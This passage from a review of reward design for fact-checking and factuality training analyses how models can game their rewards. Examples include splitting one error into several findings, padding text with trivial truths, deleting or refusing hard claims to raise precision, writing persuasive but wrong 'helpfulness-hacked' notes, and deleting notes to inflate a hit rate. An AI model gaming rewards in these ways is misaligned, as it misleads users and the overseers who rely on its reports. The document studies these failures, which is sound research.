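In OpenFC, Wang and colleagues reward the search process instead of the cited passages. This suits the open web, where no list of gold passages could be complete. They first trained their model, Qwen3-8B, on 4,361 example investigations that a stronger model had corrected step by step. They then used reinforcement learning on 7,483 claims that their model had got wrong at least once in three tries.

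A checker earns 1 point for the right verdict, 0.05 for well-formed output, and a tool bonus of up to 0.15 for searching efficiently. Attempts with three or fewer calls (searches or page visits) get no bonus, because otherwise it would favour answering from memory. For longer attempts, the bonus depends on how their number of calls compares with that of the shortest one that reached the right verdict on the same claim. If that attempt took six calls, attempts with six or seven calls earn the full bonus, those with eight or nine earn half, and those with ten or eleven earn a quarter. If no attempt with more than three calls reached the right verdict, none gets a bonus, so that training doesn't favour fast wrong answers.

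Under the formula, a wrong attempt can also earn the bonus when another attempt at the claim sets the standard, but it still earns at most 0.20 in total, while a right attempt earns at least 1. The bonus affects training more than its size suggests because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all eight attempts are right, four with the full bonus and four with half of it, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four had been right and four wrong. On claims the model reliably gets right, differences in search length therefore drive almost all of the training.

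The minimum could also encourage unnecessary calls, since a fourth call earns a bonus even if the first one provided enough evidence for a verdict. There is little sign that the model adds calls by repeating earlier ones. On a dataset of numerical claims, exact repeats fell from 8.3% of queries and page visits before reinforcement learning to 0.2% after it.

Wang and colleagues also adjust how strongly the model learns from an attempt, multiplying the advantages by 1.5 for claims whose true label is "not enough information" and by 1.2 for those with conflicting evidence. Half of the training claims are refuted and only 7% lack enough information, so a checker could otherwise do well without ever giving the rare verdicts. In terms of the cost threshold, the weights increase the penalty for errors on the rare labels.

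The other adjustment makes training ignore the text of a valid call if the website is down or the search service times out. Otherwise the model might learn to avoid a sensible action because of a failure it didn't cause. Badly formed calls still count against the model. The researchers did not test this adjustment separately.

They did test the other two, training each version once. The table shows accuracy and macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each verdict, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. The training claims included some from AVeriTeC but none from ClaimPlus.

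| Training | AVeriTeC, accuracy / macro-F1 | ClaimPlus, accuracy / macro-F1 | Searches per claim | Pages opened per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.2 / 46.5 | 62.5 / 53.8 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| Plain GRPO | 71.6 / 37.8 | 52.5 / 35.8 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| With label weights | 74.0 / 41.4 | 58.8 / 40.9 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| With tool bonus | 70.6 / 40.7 | 60.0 / 45.1 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| With both | 75.4 / 52.2 | 65.6 / 62.2 | 6.7 | 2.4 |

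Plain GRPO raised accuracy on AVeriTeC by five points but lowered macro-F1 by nine, as one would expect if the model was neglecting rare verdicts to get more of the common ones right. With the tool bonus alone, the model almost stopped opening pages and relied on the snippets in the search results. The bonus counts a search and a page visit equally, so it gives the model no incentive to read the source. Adding the label weights brought page visits back, but the experiment doesn't show why.

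Across six datasets, reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 57.7% to 70.4%, compared with 65.0% for GPT-5.4 with its own web search. The largest gains were on two datasets that had supplied training claims. The label weights did not lead the model to overuse "not enough information". After training, it recognised only 11% of such claims on AVeriTeC and 6% on a set of climate claims, though it was right 57% and 83% of the time when it gave this verdict. *Veri-R1* trained on equal numbers of claims with each label, which may be why its models tended to overuse the verdict.

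### When the process earns more than the result

*DeLIVeR* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trains only the part of the checker that writes questions. For each claim, this part writes four to eight questions and uses them to search a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as linked pairs of entities. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, reads the results and gives the verdict.

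The reward gives 0.15 for correct format, up to 0.60 for the variety of the questions and 0.25 for accuracy, which another language model judges from the retrieved evidence. Variety is the share of desired question types that the list of questions covers (who, what, when, where, how, and questions that look for contradictions). A correctly formatted list that covers every type but fails on accuracy earns 0.75, more than the 0.70 for one that succeeds on accuracy but covers half the types. A model could therefore gain by asking when and where something happened even if neither matters to the claim.

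Nguyen and colleagues don't report results with each reward term removed, so it isn't known whether their model did this. They examined 200 wrong verdicts on political claims by hand. Irrelevant questions appeared in 16% and redundant ones in 14%. The most common fault, found in 48%, was retrieved evidence that matched the questions poorly. The largest reward term doesn't measure this fault, and they recommend penalising it more heavily. The full system had an F1 of 80 to 85 on three datasets, about ten points above the best alternative they tested, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the knowledge graph from that of the trained questions.

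### Rewards without an answer key

Answer keys are slow to produce, and a new rumour on social media doesn't have one. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, relies instead on users who volunteer. They write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

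The scoring algorithm fits this formula to all the ratings:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from only one side. Suppose 80 raters have viewpoint −1 and 20 have viewpoint +1, and ignore the first two terms. Note A gets an average rating of 0.9 from the larger group and 0.1 from the smaller, while note B gets 0.7 from both. Note A has the higher overall average, 0.74. But fitting the formula gives note A a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of −0.4, and note B a helpfulness of 0.7 and no slant. Note B ranks higher because notes are ranked by helpfulness.

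Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using this score to train models that write notes. A reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the reward would be the expected helpfulness score calculated from those predictions. Human raters would still decide which notes appear. The group, which includes members of the Community Notes team, argues that language models can write more notes than volunteers, and write them much faster, and that readers will trust the notes because a varied public approves them.

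The proposed reward has no separate term for truth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on it might learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They also warn that notes could converge on a bland, inoffensive style, that volunteers might lose interest, and that too many notes could overwhelm the raters. Their suggestions include rewarding originality and giving raters AI tools that argue for and against a note.

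X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. In a three-month field test, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The writer used existing models with instructions and was not trained on ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and right-leaning raters only about 0.01 higher. A smaller share of the AI notes reached helpful status (13% against 18%), but they appeared later and received fewer ratings.

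Judging by the reasons raters attached to their ratings, the AI writer's advantage was linked mainly to better sources and more neutral language. Among ratings that were less than fully positive, raters marked the AI note incorrect in 24.0% of cases and the human note in 22.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. They marked AI notes "not needed" more often than human notes (37% against 26%), often because the writer had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim, which would be a false alarm in a fact-checker.

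X's own AI writer comes closer to the 2025 proposal. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* as a version of the company's Grok model further trained on what people had previously found helpful. Other models predict approval to choose the posts, filter the drafts and delete notes that are doing badly. In June 2026 the AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, and its notes received 22% of all ratings.

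X also rewards AI writers directly by letting successful ones publish more. Their quota depends on a hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all counted notes

A writer's hit rate is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10% lets it write 50 notes a day, and 20% lets it write 500. A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10%. If it deletes the five before their unhelpful status becomes official, they still count in the total but are no longer subtracted from the helpful notes, and the rate rises to 15%. Miller and colleagues present deletion as a way to save raters' time, and they count deleted notes as low quality in their evaluation.

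Choosing posts by expected approval also excludes some posts on which humans wrote a helpful note. The selection model discards 83% of the candidate posts in the largest feed, which reduces the feed's coverage of such posts from 73% to 56%. A discarded post can be considered again, because posts move into smaller feeds as more users question them. After filtering, the second-largest feed still covers 65% of the posts with a helpful human note. But the typical post is about nine hours old when it appears there, compared with three hours in the largest feed, so its note may come hours later.

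It is too early to tell whether volunteers are losing interest. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI writers. Miller and colleagues think volunteers saw no need to add an alternative, but the figure would be the same if they had stopped trying to write notes. Volunteers also have a new role. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a format X introduced in February 2026, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it using volunteers' ratings and suggestions.

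None of these results measures how often AI notes are wrong. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but X had no AI note writers then. Testing for helpfulness hacking would require independent fact-checkers to examine a sample of notes that raters had already approved.

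## Rewards for finding errors in a long text

A checker that reviews a whole article has to return a list of errors instead of one verdict, because the user needs to know which statements are wrong. A single claim has one right verdict, but a list can be any length and can repeat the same error in different words. The checker may also invent errors, so the developer needs a way to judge each *finding*, meaning each error the checker reports.

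### Points per finding and points for the verdict

Suppose a biography of Owen contains two errors. It dates his comeback to 2017 instead of 2016, and it gives the wrong birthplace. One reward gives 1 point for each real error the checker reports and deducts 1 for each one it invents. Another gives 1 point for correctly judging whether the text contains any errors.

| Checker's report | Points per finding | Points for the verdict |
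|---|---|---|
| Both errors, once each | 2 | 1 |
| The date in three versions, the birthplace not at all | 3 | 1 |
| One invented error, neither real one | −1 | 1 |
| No errors | 0 | 0 |

A checker might report one error three times, saying that Owen didn't return in 2017, that he returned in 2016, and that he came back one year after his injury rather than two. All three findings are correct, so a judge who looks at one finding at a time would approve each of them. The checker gets more reward for rewording an error it has already found than for looking for the other error in the text. A larger penalty for false alarms wouldn't help, because none of the three is a false alarm.

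Rewarding a checker only for its verdict on whether a text contains errors removes the incentive to report one error as several. But if the text has two errors, a checker that reports only an invented error gets the same reward as one that finds both real errors.

### Matching findings to marked passages

If human reviewers have marked the errors in a text, a developer can reward a checker for marking the same passages. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to mark passages that a text's source documents contradict or fail to support. The reward is an F1 score that compares the characters the checker marked with those the reviewers marked. Repeating or splitting a finding doesn't raise the score, because each character counts only once. If the text has no errors, an empty list of findings scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

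A reward that counts characters gives a wrong date much less weight than a long invented sentence in the same text. Short errors also make the reward unstable. Dong and colleagues note that misplacing a boundary by one token can cut F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. *HalluScope* (2026), which checks the output of models that handle images, instead pairs the reported passages with the marked ones to maximize their total overlap. In a one-to-one pairing, a second report of the same error is left unmatched.

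The F1 reward also favours caution. Let h be the probability that a text contains an error, and f the average F1 that the checker's marks would get if it does. Marking something earns hf on average and an empty list earns 1 − h, so marking is better only if

h > 1 ÷ (1 + f)

With f = 0.6, the checker should return an empty list unless it is at least 62.5% sure that the text contains an error. The results fit this calculation. Ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward raised precision from 57.5% to 66.4% and lowered recall from 59.9% to 55.1%. The share of flawed texts in which the model reported any error fell from 86.0% to 80.5%. Dong and colleagues brought recall back to 59.8%, with precision at 67.3%, by having a larger model give hints that didn't reveal the answer during training.

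Rewarding a checker for marking where the errors are mostly improves the marking, not the verdict on the whole text. In *HARPO* (2026), adding such a reward raised F1 for the marked passages from 44.4% to 50.4%, but F1 for the verdict only from 77.4% to 78.1%, a difference that a test of verdicts alone would hardly show. The reward also requires texts whose errors are already marked, which are hard to produce automatically. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) rewards only the verdict because it trains the checker on errors written by another model, usually a small one that can't reliably mark where its own errors are.

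### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards findings

A flaw in a proof may be a missing step, which a checker can't mark in the text. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a checker that describes flaws in words instead of marking them. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scores 0.

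The checker reads a problem and a proof, lists any issues, and predicts the score. If it predicts s′ and the experts gave s, then:

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

A checker that scores a proof 0, 0.5 or 1 receives a reward of 1 for the right score, 0.5 for a score that is half a point off, and 0 for mistaking a fatally flawed proof for a perfect one. This reward favours the middle score when the checker is unsure. If the checker assigns probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% to the scores 0, 0.5 and 1, answering 0.5 earns 0.6 on average, while answering 0 or 1 earns 0.5, even though 0.5 is the least likely to be right.

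The more serious problem is that the formula leaves out the list of issues. On a flawed proof, the checker can predict the right score, support it with errors that don't exist, and still get the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge the findings, a method they call *meta-verification*. Experts graded a set of the checker's analyses, and the second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the issues it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if they all hold up, or 0.5 if they do but the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't match them. The checker's new reward is a product:

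reward = format (0 or 1) × score reward × findings grade

The table applies it to correctly formatted analyses of a proof with a fatal gap, which the experts scored 0.

| Analysis | Score reward | Findings grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, identifies the gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, identifies the gap and adds an invented error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, reports only an invented error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
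| Score 0.5, reports only a real minor slip | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score 1, reports no issues | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The grade of 1 in the last row is deliberate. The meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. The checker therefore loses points for a missed error only through the score.

Under this reward, a model gains nothing by repeating a finding in different words or by finding a second fatal error, because the grade doesn't rise with the number of findings. Every extra finding might also be wrong and halve the reward. The model therefore does best by reporting just enough to justify the score. That is sufficient for a proof, which a single fatal error ruins, but an editor would want to know about both errors in Owen's biography.

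On held-out proofs, the average findings grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker predicted scores as accurately as before. The meta-verifier supplied both these grades and the reward, so part of the gain may come from findings that it accepts but a mathematician would not. Experts could test how much of the gain is real by grading analyses from before and after the change without knowing which was which.

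### Treating silence as proof of correctness

Scoring hard proofs takes experts a long time, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of new ones. The checker writes several independent analyses of each proof. If an analysis reports issues, the meta-verifier checks its findings several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm them. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If none of the analyses contains a confirmed issue, the proof is labelled correct. The remaining proofs go to experts or are thrown away.

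In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

The procedure assumes that repeated checks would have found any real flaw. If each check has an independent 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, eight checks will all miss it about 6% of the time, and 64 checks almost never will. But if the model can't recognise that kind of flaw, more checks won't help. The procedure then labels the flawed proof correct, and the next version of the checker learns from that label.

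Results from another proof checker suggest that such blind spots are common. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a checker that rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs in a single pass. Accepting a proof only if all eight passes accepted it raised the figure to 85.0%. If each pass had an independent 77% chance of rejecting an invalid proof, fewer than one in 100,000 would get through. Instead, 15% did, so the passes must largely have missed the same flaws. The test set had only 94 proofs, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

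### CriticGPT and the cost of a longer list

Developers faced the same problem earlier with computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, which gave the researchers an answer key. The contractors also tried to insert bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

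Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to compare them with. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than bugs reviewers had found in ordinary ChatGPT output, so the training data didn't closely resemble natural errors. For the same reason, recall measured on planted errors may differ from recall on natural ones.

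The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the known bug, and the more likely it was to include an invented bug or a trivial complaint. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT cautious, with higher precision and lower recall. The researchers adjusted this after training by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of:

predicted rating + bonus × number of highlighted passages

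A larger bonus per finding selects longer lists, with more real bugs and more invented ones. Splitting one comment into two could also raise a critique's score, unless the predicted rating fell by at least as much as the added bonus. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus size would be best for producing training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

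CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a human who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. About three-quarters of its reports did not reveal a problem that serious.

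Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and put a value on showing a finding to a programmer. If p is the probability that the finding is correct:

value = p × benefit − cost of checking − (1 − p) × damage from a false alarm

If a correct finding gains 10 points, a wrong one loses 2, and every finding loses 1 for the time someone spends checking it, a finding is worth showing when its probability p of being correct is above 25%. Duplicates should be left out because they take time to check but add no benefit. Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall in the version that programmers use, because people stop using a noisy tool. They prefer the opposite balance for checkers that train code-writing models. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments.

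### Paying only for errors that a validator confirms

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic and a writer against each other. The writer produces a short biography, and the critic names one fact in it that is likely to be wrong. An outside validator, in this case FActScore with Wikipedia as its source, checks only that fact. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the fact is wrong, the writer gets 1 if it is right, and the other gets 0. Because the critic names only one fact per attempt, it can't increase its reward by reporting one error as several. It also gets nothing for an invented error, as long as the validator judges the fact correctly.

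The method depends heavily on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the writer's factual precision fell from 0.619 before training to 0.607 after.

The critic also has to keep learning. When the researchers froze it in one run, the writer soon learned to avoid the errors it looked for, and about 81% of the facts the critic named were correct. With a critic that kept training, that share rose more slowly and reached only about 60%. On programming tasks, where the critic proposes test cases, the share of tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a frozen critic but stayed above 39% with a trained one.

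Checking one suspicious fact instead of every fact saves a lot of work. For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues used about 77,000 checks and reached a factual precision of 0.889, while a method that checked every fact used about 439,000 and reached 0.867. FActScore was again both the source of the reward and the measure of success, so any systematic errors in FActScore would affect both. For example, a critic could be rewarded for flagging true facts that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

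The validator can also be a trained model. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one model proposes as many errors in a solution as it can, and a second learns to separate substantial errors from minor or invented ones. The system judges the solution by the error that the second model rates most likely to be substantial. Repeating that error in the same words doesn't change the judgment, but a longer list makes the second model more likely to mistake an invented error for a substantial one.

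### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues measured how often checkers reject a bad proof without identifying what is wrong with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts' notes. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with wrong or incomplete explanations.

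They also trained one checker with a reward for the verdict alone and another with a reward for explanations that agreed with the experts' notes. The second checker rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, while the first rejected 67.3%, and the second also accepted slightly more valid proofs. This is better evidence for rewarding the findings than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 in DeepSeekMath-V2, because expert labels determined which verdicts were right, rather than the judge that supplied the reward. The judge's task was also easier, since it could read the experts' notes, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. But the test set had only 94 proofs, and the difference between the two checkers amounts to fewer than five of them.

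Similar rewards have helped outside mathematics. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trains models that judge other models' answers and rewards them only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. The share of their reasons that agreed with human ones rose from 25% to 37%.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards an image checker without using a second model. The checker draws a box around the error, and a simple rule measures how much that box overlaps the correct one. This improved verdicts about as much as having another model compare written explanations, and each reward took 0.02 milliseconds to compute instead of 20.

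Zhang and colleagues also found that combining the verdict and the location in one reward did little to improve verdict accuracy. If the reward is the product of a verdict score and a location score, a checker gets credit for locating an error only when its verdict is right, so a weak checker rarely gets any signal about location. Training the two skills as separate tasks worked better. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a product reward with the same structure, although its checker started out much stronger.

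### From proofs and code to factual claims

Findings probably need to be judged in fact-checking too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) shows that models rarely reach the right final answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, because a wrong method is unlikely to produce the right number. But when models chose the better of two answers, they made the right choice with a flawed critique in 26% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. A fact-checker that picks one of two to four verdicts is much closer to the second situation.

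In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge who rejects a flawed answer without finding the flaw may be relying on cues that fail on harder questions. To make this testable, they collected long answers with errors marked by experts in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and the constructed language Lojban.

It is less clear that the remedies carry over. A meta-verifier can usually judge an objection to a proof by reading the proof, because the argument is supposed to be complete. But it can't tell from the biography alone whether Owen returned in 2016 or 2017. Without search, it would have to rely on what it learned in training, and if it comes from the same model family as the checker, it may have learned the same wrong date. It therefore needs outside evidence, as in RLAC, and its judgements can then be no better than that evidence.

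Concluding that a text is correct because no check found an error is also riskier for factual claims than for proofs. When 64 checks of a complete proof find no flaw, each has at least examined the whole argument, but 64 searches about a little-known surfer may turn up no relevant pages.

The experiments on factual text described here all used a fixed reference, either documents supplied with the text or Wikipedia. A developer who used the open web as the reference would also have to decide how to reward findings that the validator can neither confirm nor reject. Counting them as valid encourages the checker to object to obscure claims, while counting them as invented discourages the checker from reporting errors that are hard to document.

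## Rewarding a writer for a low error rate

To reduce a writer's mistakes, a developer can use a checker's verdicts as the writer's reward. The obvious choice is factual precision, S/T, where T is the number of claims in the text and S is the number the checker finds supported. A writer can raise this ratio by getting more facts right, but also by adding easy claims, leaving out hard ones or declining to answer.

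### What factual precision pays for

A writer can raise its factual precision without telling the reader anything new. Suppose it writes a biography of Owen with ten claims, and the checker supports eight of them, for a factual precision of 0.80. Adding ten trivial truths, such as that surfers ride waves, raises the score to 0.90, because 18 of 20 claims are now supported. Deleting the two unsupported claims from the original raises it to 1.00. A biography consisting only of the sentence "Owen is a surfer" also scores 1.00.

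*FActScore*, which introduced the measure, warns that a model may score higher by abstaining often or by stating fewer facts. The score is averaged over only the prompts the model answers, so refusing the hard ones raises it. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, notes that the measure also assumes every fact is equally important, so a remark about waves counts as much as the year of Owen's comeback.

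The incentive to delete claims is stronger than the example suggests. If S of a writer's T claims are supported, adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected precision from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1), which is higher only if p is greater than S/T. A writer with a precision of 0.80 can raise its expected score by cutting a claim that has a 75% chance of being supported. The cut also raises the threshold for the next claim. The writer maximises its expected precision by stating only the claim most likely to be supported.

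### Adding terms for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to close these loopholes. They count claims with VeriScore, a later tool that extracts only claims that evidence could settle and looks them up with a web search. Their reward is:

reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The second term rewards detail. The third comes from a language model that compares the answer with one from the original, untrained model and picks the better one. The weights λ and μ set the importance of these terms. A badly formatted answer gets −1. The table applies the first two terms to Owen's biography.

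| Biography | S/T | S/(T + 1) | With detail term, λ = 0.01 | With detail term, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 of 10 supported | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Ten trivial truths added | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| Two doubtful claims deleted | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Both changes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| One safe sentence | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The extra 1 in the denominator, which prevents division by zero, gives the single safe sentence the lowest reward. Deleting the two doubtful claims still raises the reward, and so does padding. The detail term raises the reward for padding further because it counts every supported claim, whether or not the claim concerns Owen. With λ at 0.1, padding gets a higher reward than deleting the doubtful claims.

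Only the relevance term discourages padding, and it adds at most 0.1 to the reward when μ is 0.1, as in the experiments. Padding the original biography adds 0.13 to the first term, so it raises the total reward even if the judge then prefers the other answer. Padding the trimmed biography adds only 0.06, so the relevance term can outweigh that gain. But if the writer has so little information about Owen that it would lose the comparison anyway, padding raises the first term without lowering the relevance term. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

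Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on its own most factual answers and then with versions of this reward. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
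|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version rewarded for precision and detail had the highest precision but the least popular answers, because it had learned to add true but irrelevant general statements. The researchers rewarded their main model for precision and relevance, but not detail. They did not have people check any of the answers, though they used different models for training and for the final evaluation.

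Another way to reward detail is to specify which facts an answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewards based on FActScore consistently sacrificed coverage for precision. They sample eight answers from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and keep the supported and important ones as a checklist. Part of the reward is the share of the checklist that a new answer covers, so adding trivial truths doesn't raise this part and deleting a listed fact lowers it. The checklist can contain only facts that the original model produces at least some of the time, so it encourages the writer to include those facts, not to learn new ones.

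### Paying only for an answer without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the ratio with an all-or-nothing reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). A search collects passages related to the answer, and a model compares the whole answer with them. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

If the passages contradict the two doubtful claims about Owen, his biography earns 0 with or without the ten trivial truths, so padding doesn't help. Deleting the two claims raises the reward to 1, but so does cutting the biography to one safe sentence or answering "I don't know". A false claim also passes if none of the passages mention the subject.

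Under this reward, an extra claim can only lower the chance of success. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims passes 82% of the time and one with thirty passes 55% of the time. Only the usual penalty for moving away from the original model keeps answers long. When that penalty was weak, the writer gave very short, uninformative answers. Tripling it prevented this.

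The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and compared Binary RAR with a reward based on VeriScore.

| Measure | Original model | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed (8.8 to 8.6), so the writer had mostly deleted errors. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training (20.6% against 20.2%), so it had learned when to decline to answer but hadn't learned more facts.

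The VeriScore reward in this comparison, as the researchers describe it, had no relevance term. Its poor result on AlpacaEval matches the results of the versions without that term in the earlier table, so the comparison doesn't show that Binary RAR is better than rewarding precision and relevance together. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The writer then produced true but less relevant statements, which suggests that the all-or-nothing score prevents padding.

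*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of reward as baselines for its own method. Its score combines precision with the number of supported claims. On Qwen3-8B, the score went from 65.6 to 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and to 65.8 with Binary RAR, so neither made much difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two rewards raised it from 61.5 to 68.0 and 68.1 respectively. The different measure doesn't readily explain the weak result on Qwen3-8B, because deleting false claims while keeping the true ones should raise this score too. Researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method.

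### Five methods on one model

Published gains are hard to compare because each project uses its own model, prompts and scoring. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first independent reproduction of five methods. They call the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues FactGRPO. They first rebuilt each method as closely as they could in its original setup.

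| Method | What the training favours | Result when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with higher factual precision | Factual gain reproduced, but answers won 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons, against 51.2% in the original |
| FactAlign | Answers with many supported claims and few unsupported ones | Released model scored 2.7 points above its base, but a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| FactGRPO | Precision and relevance, as above | Precision rose 1.1 and 2.8 points on two test sets, against about 20 in the original, after a tenth of the training |
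| KnowRL | Correct answers, then refusals | Gain reproduced, but with far more refusals |
| FAITH | Correct short answers | Reinforcement learning added 0.3 points, against 1.2 in the original |

They then trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them with the untrained model. The tests were two sets of short questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of prompts for long answers, one of biography requests and one of general factual requests (Alpaca-Fact). The last column of the table excludes claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the prompt.

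| Method | SimpleQA, correct | TruthfulQA, correct | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
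| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model, and only two gains were statistically significant. FAITH gained precision on relevant claims because its answers contained almost no claims. FactGRPO's F1 for relevant claims in biographies rose by 0.017, but this gain stopped being significant when the researchers changed the number of claims they expected in a full answer.

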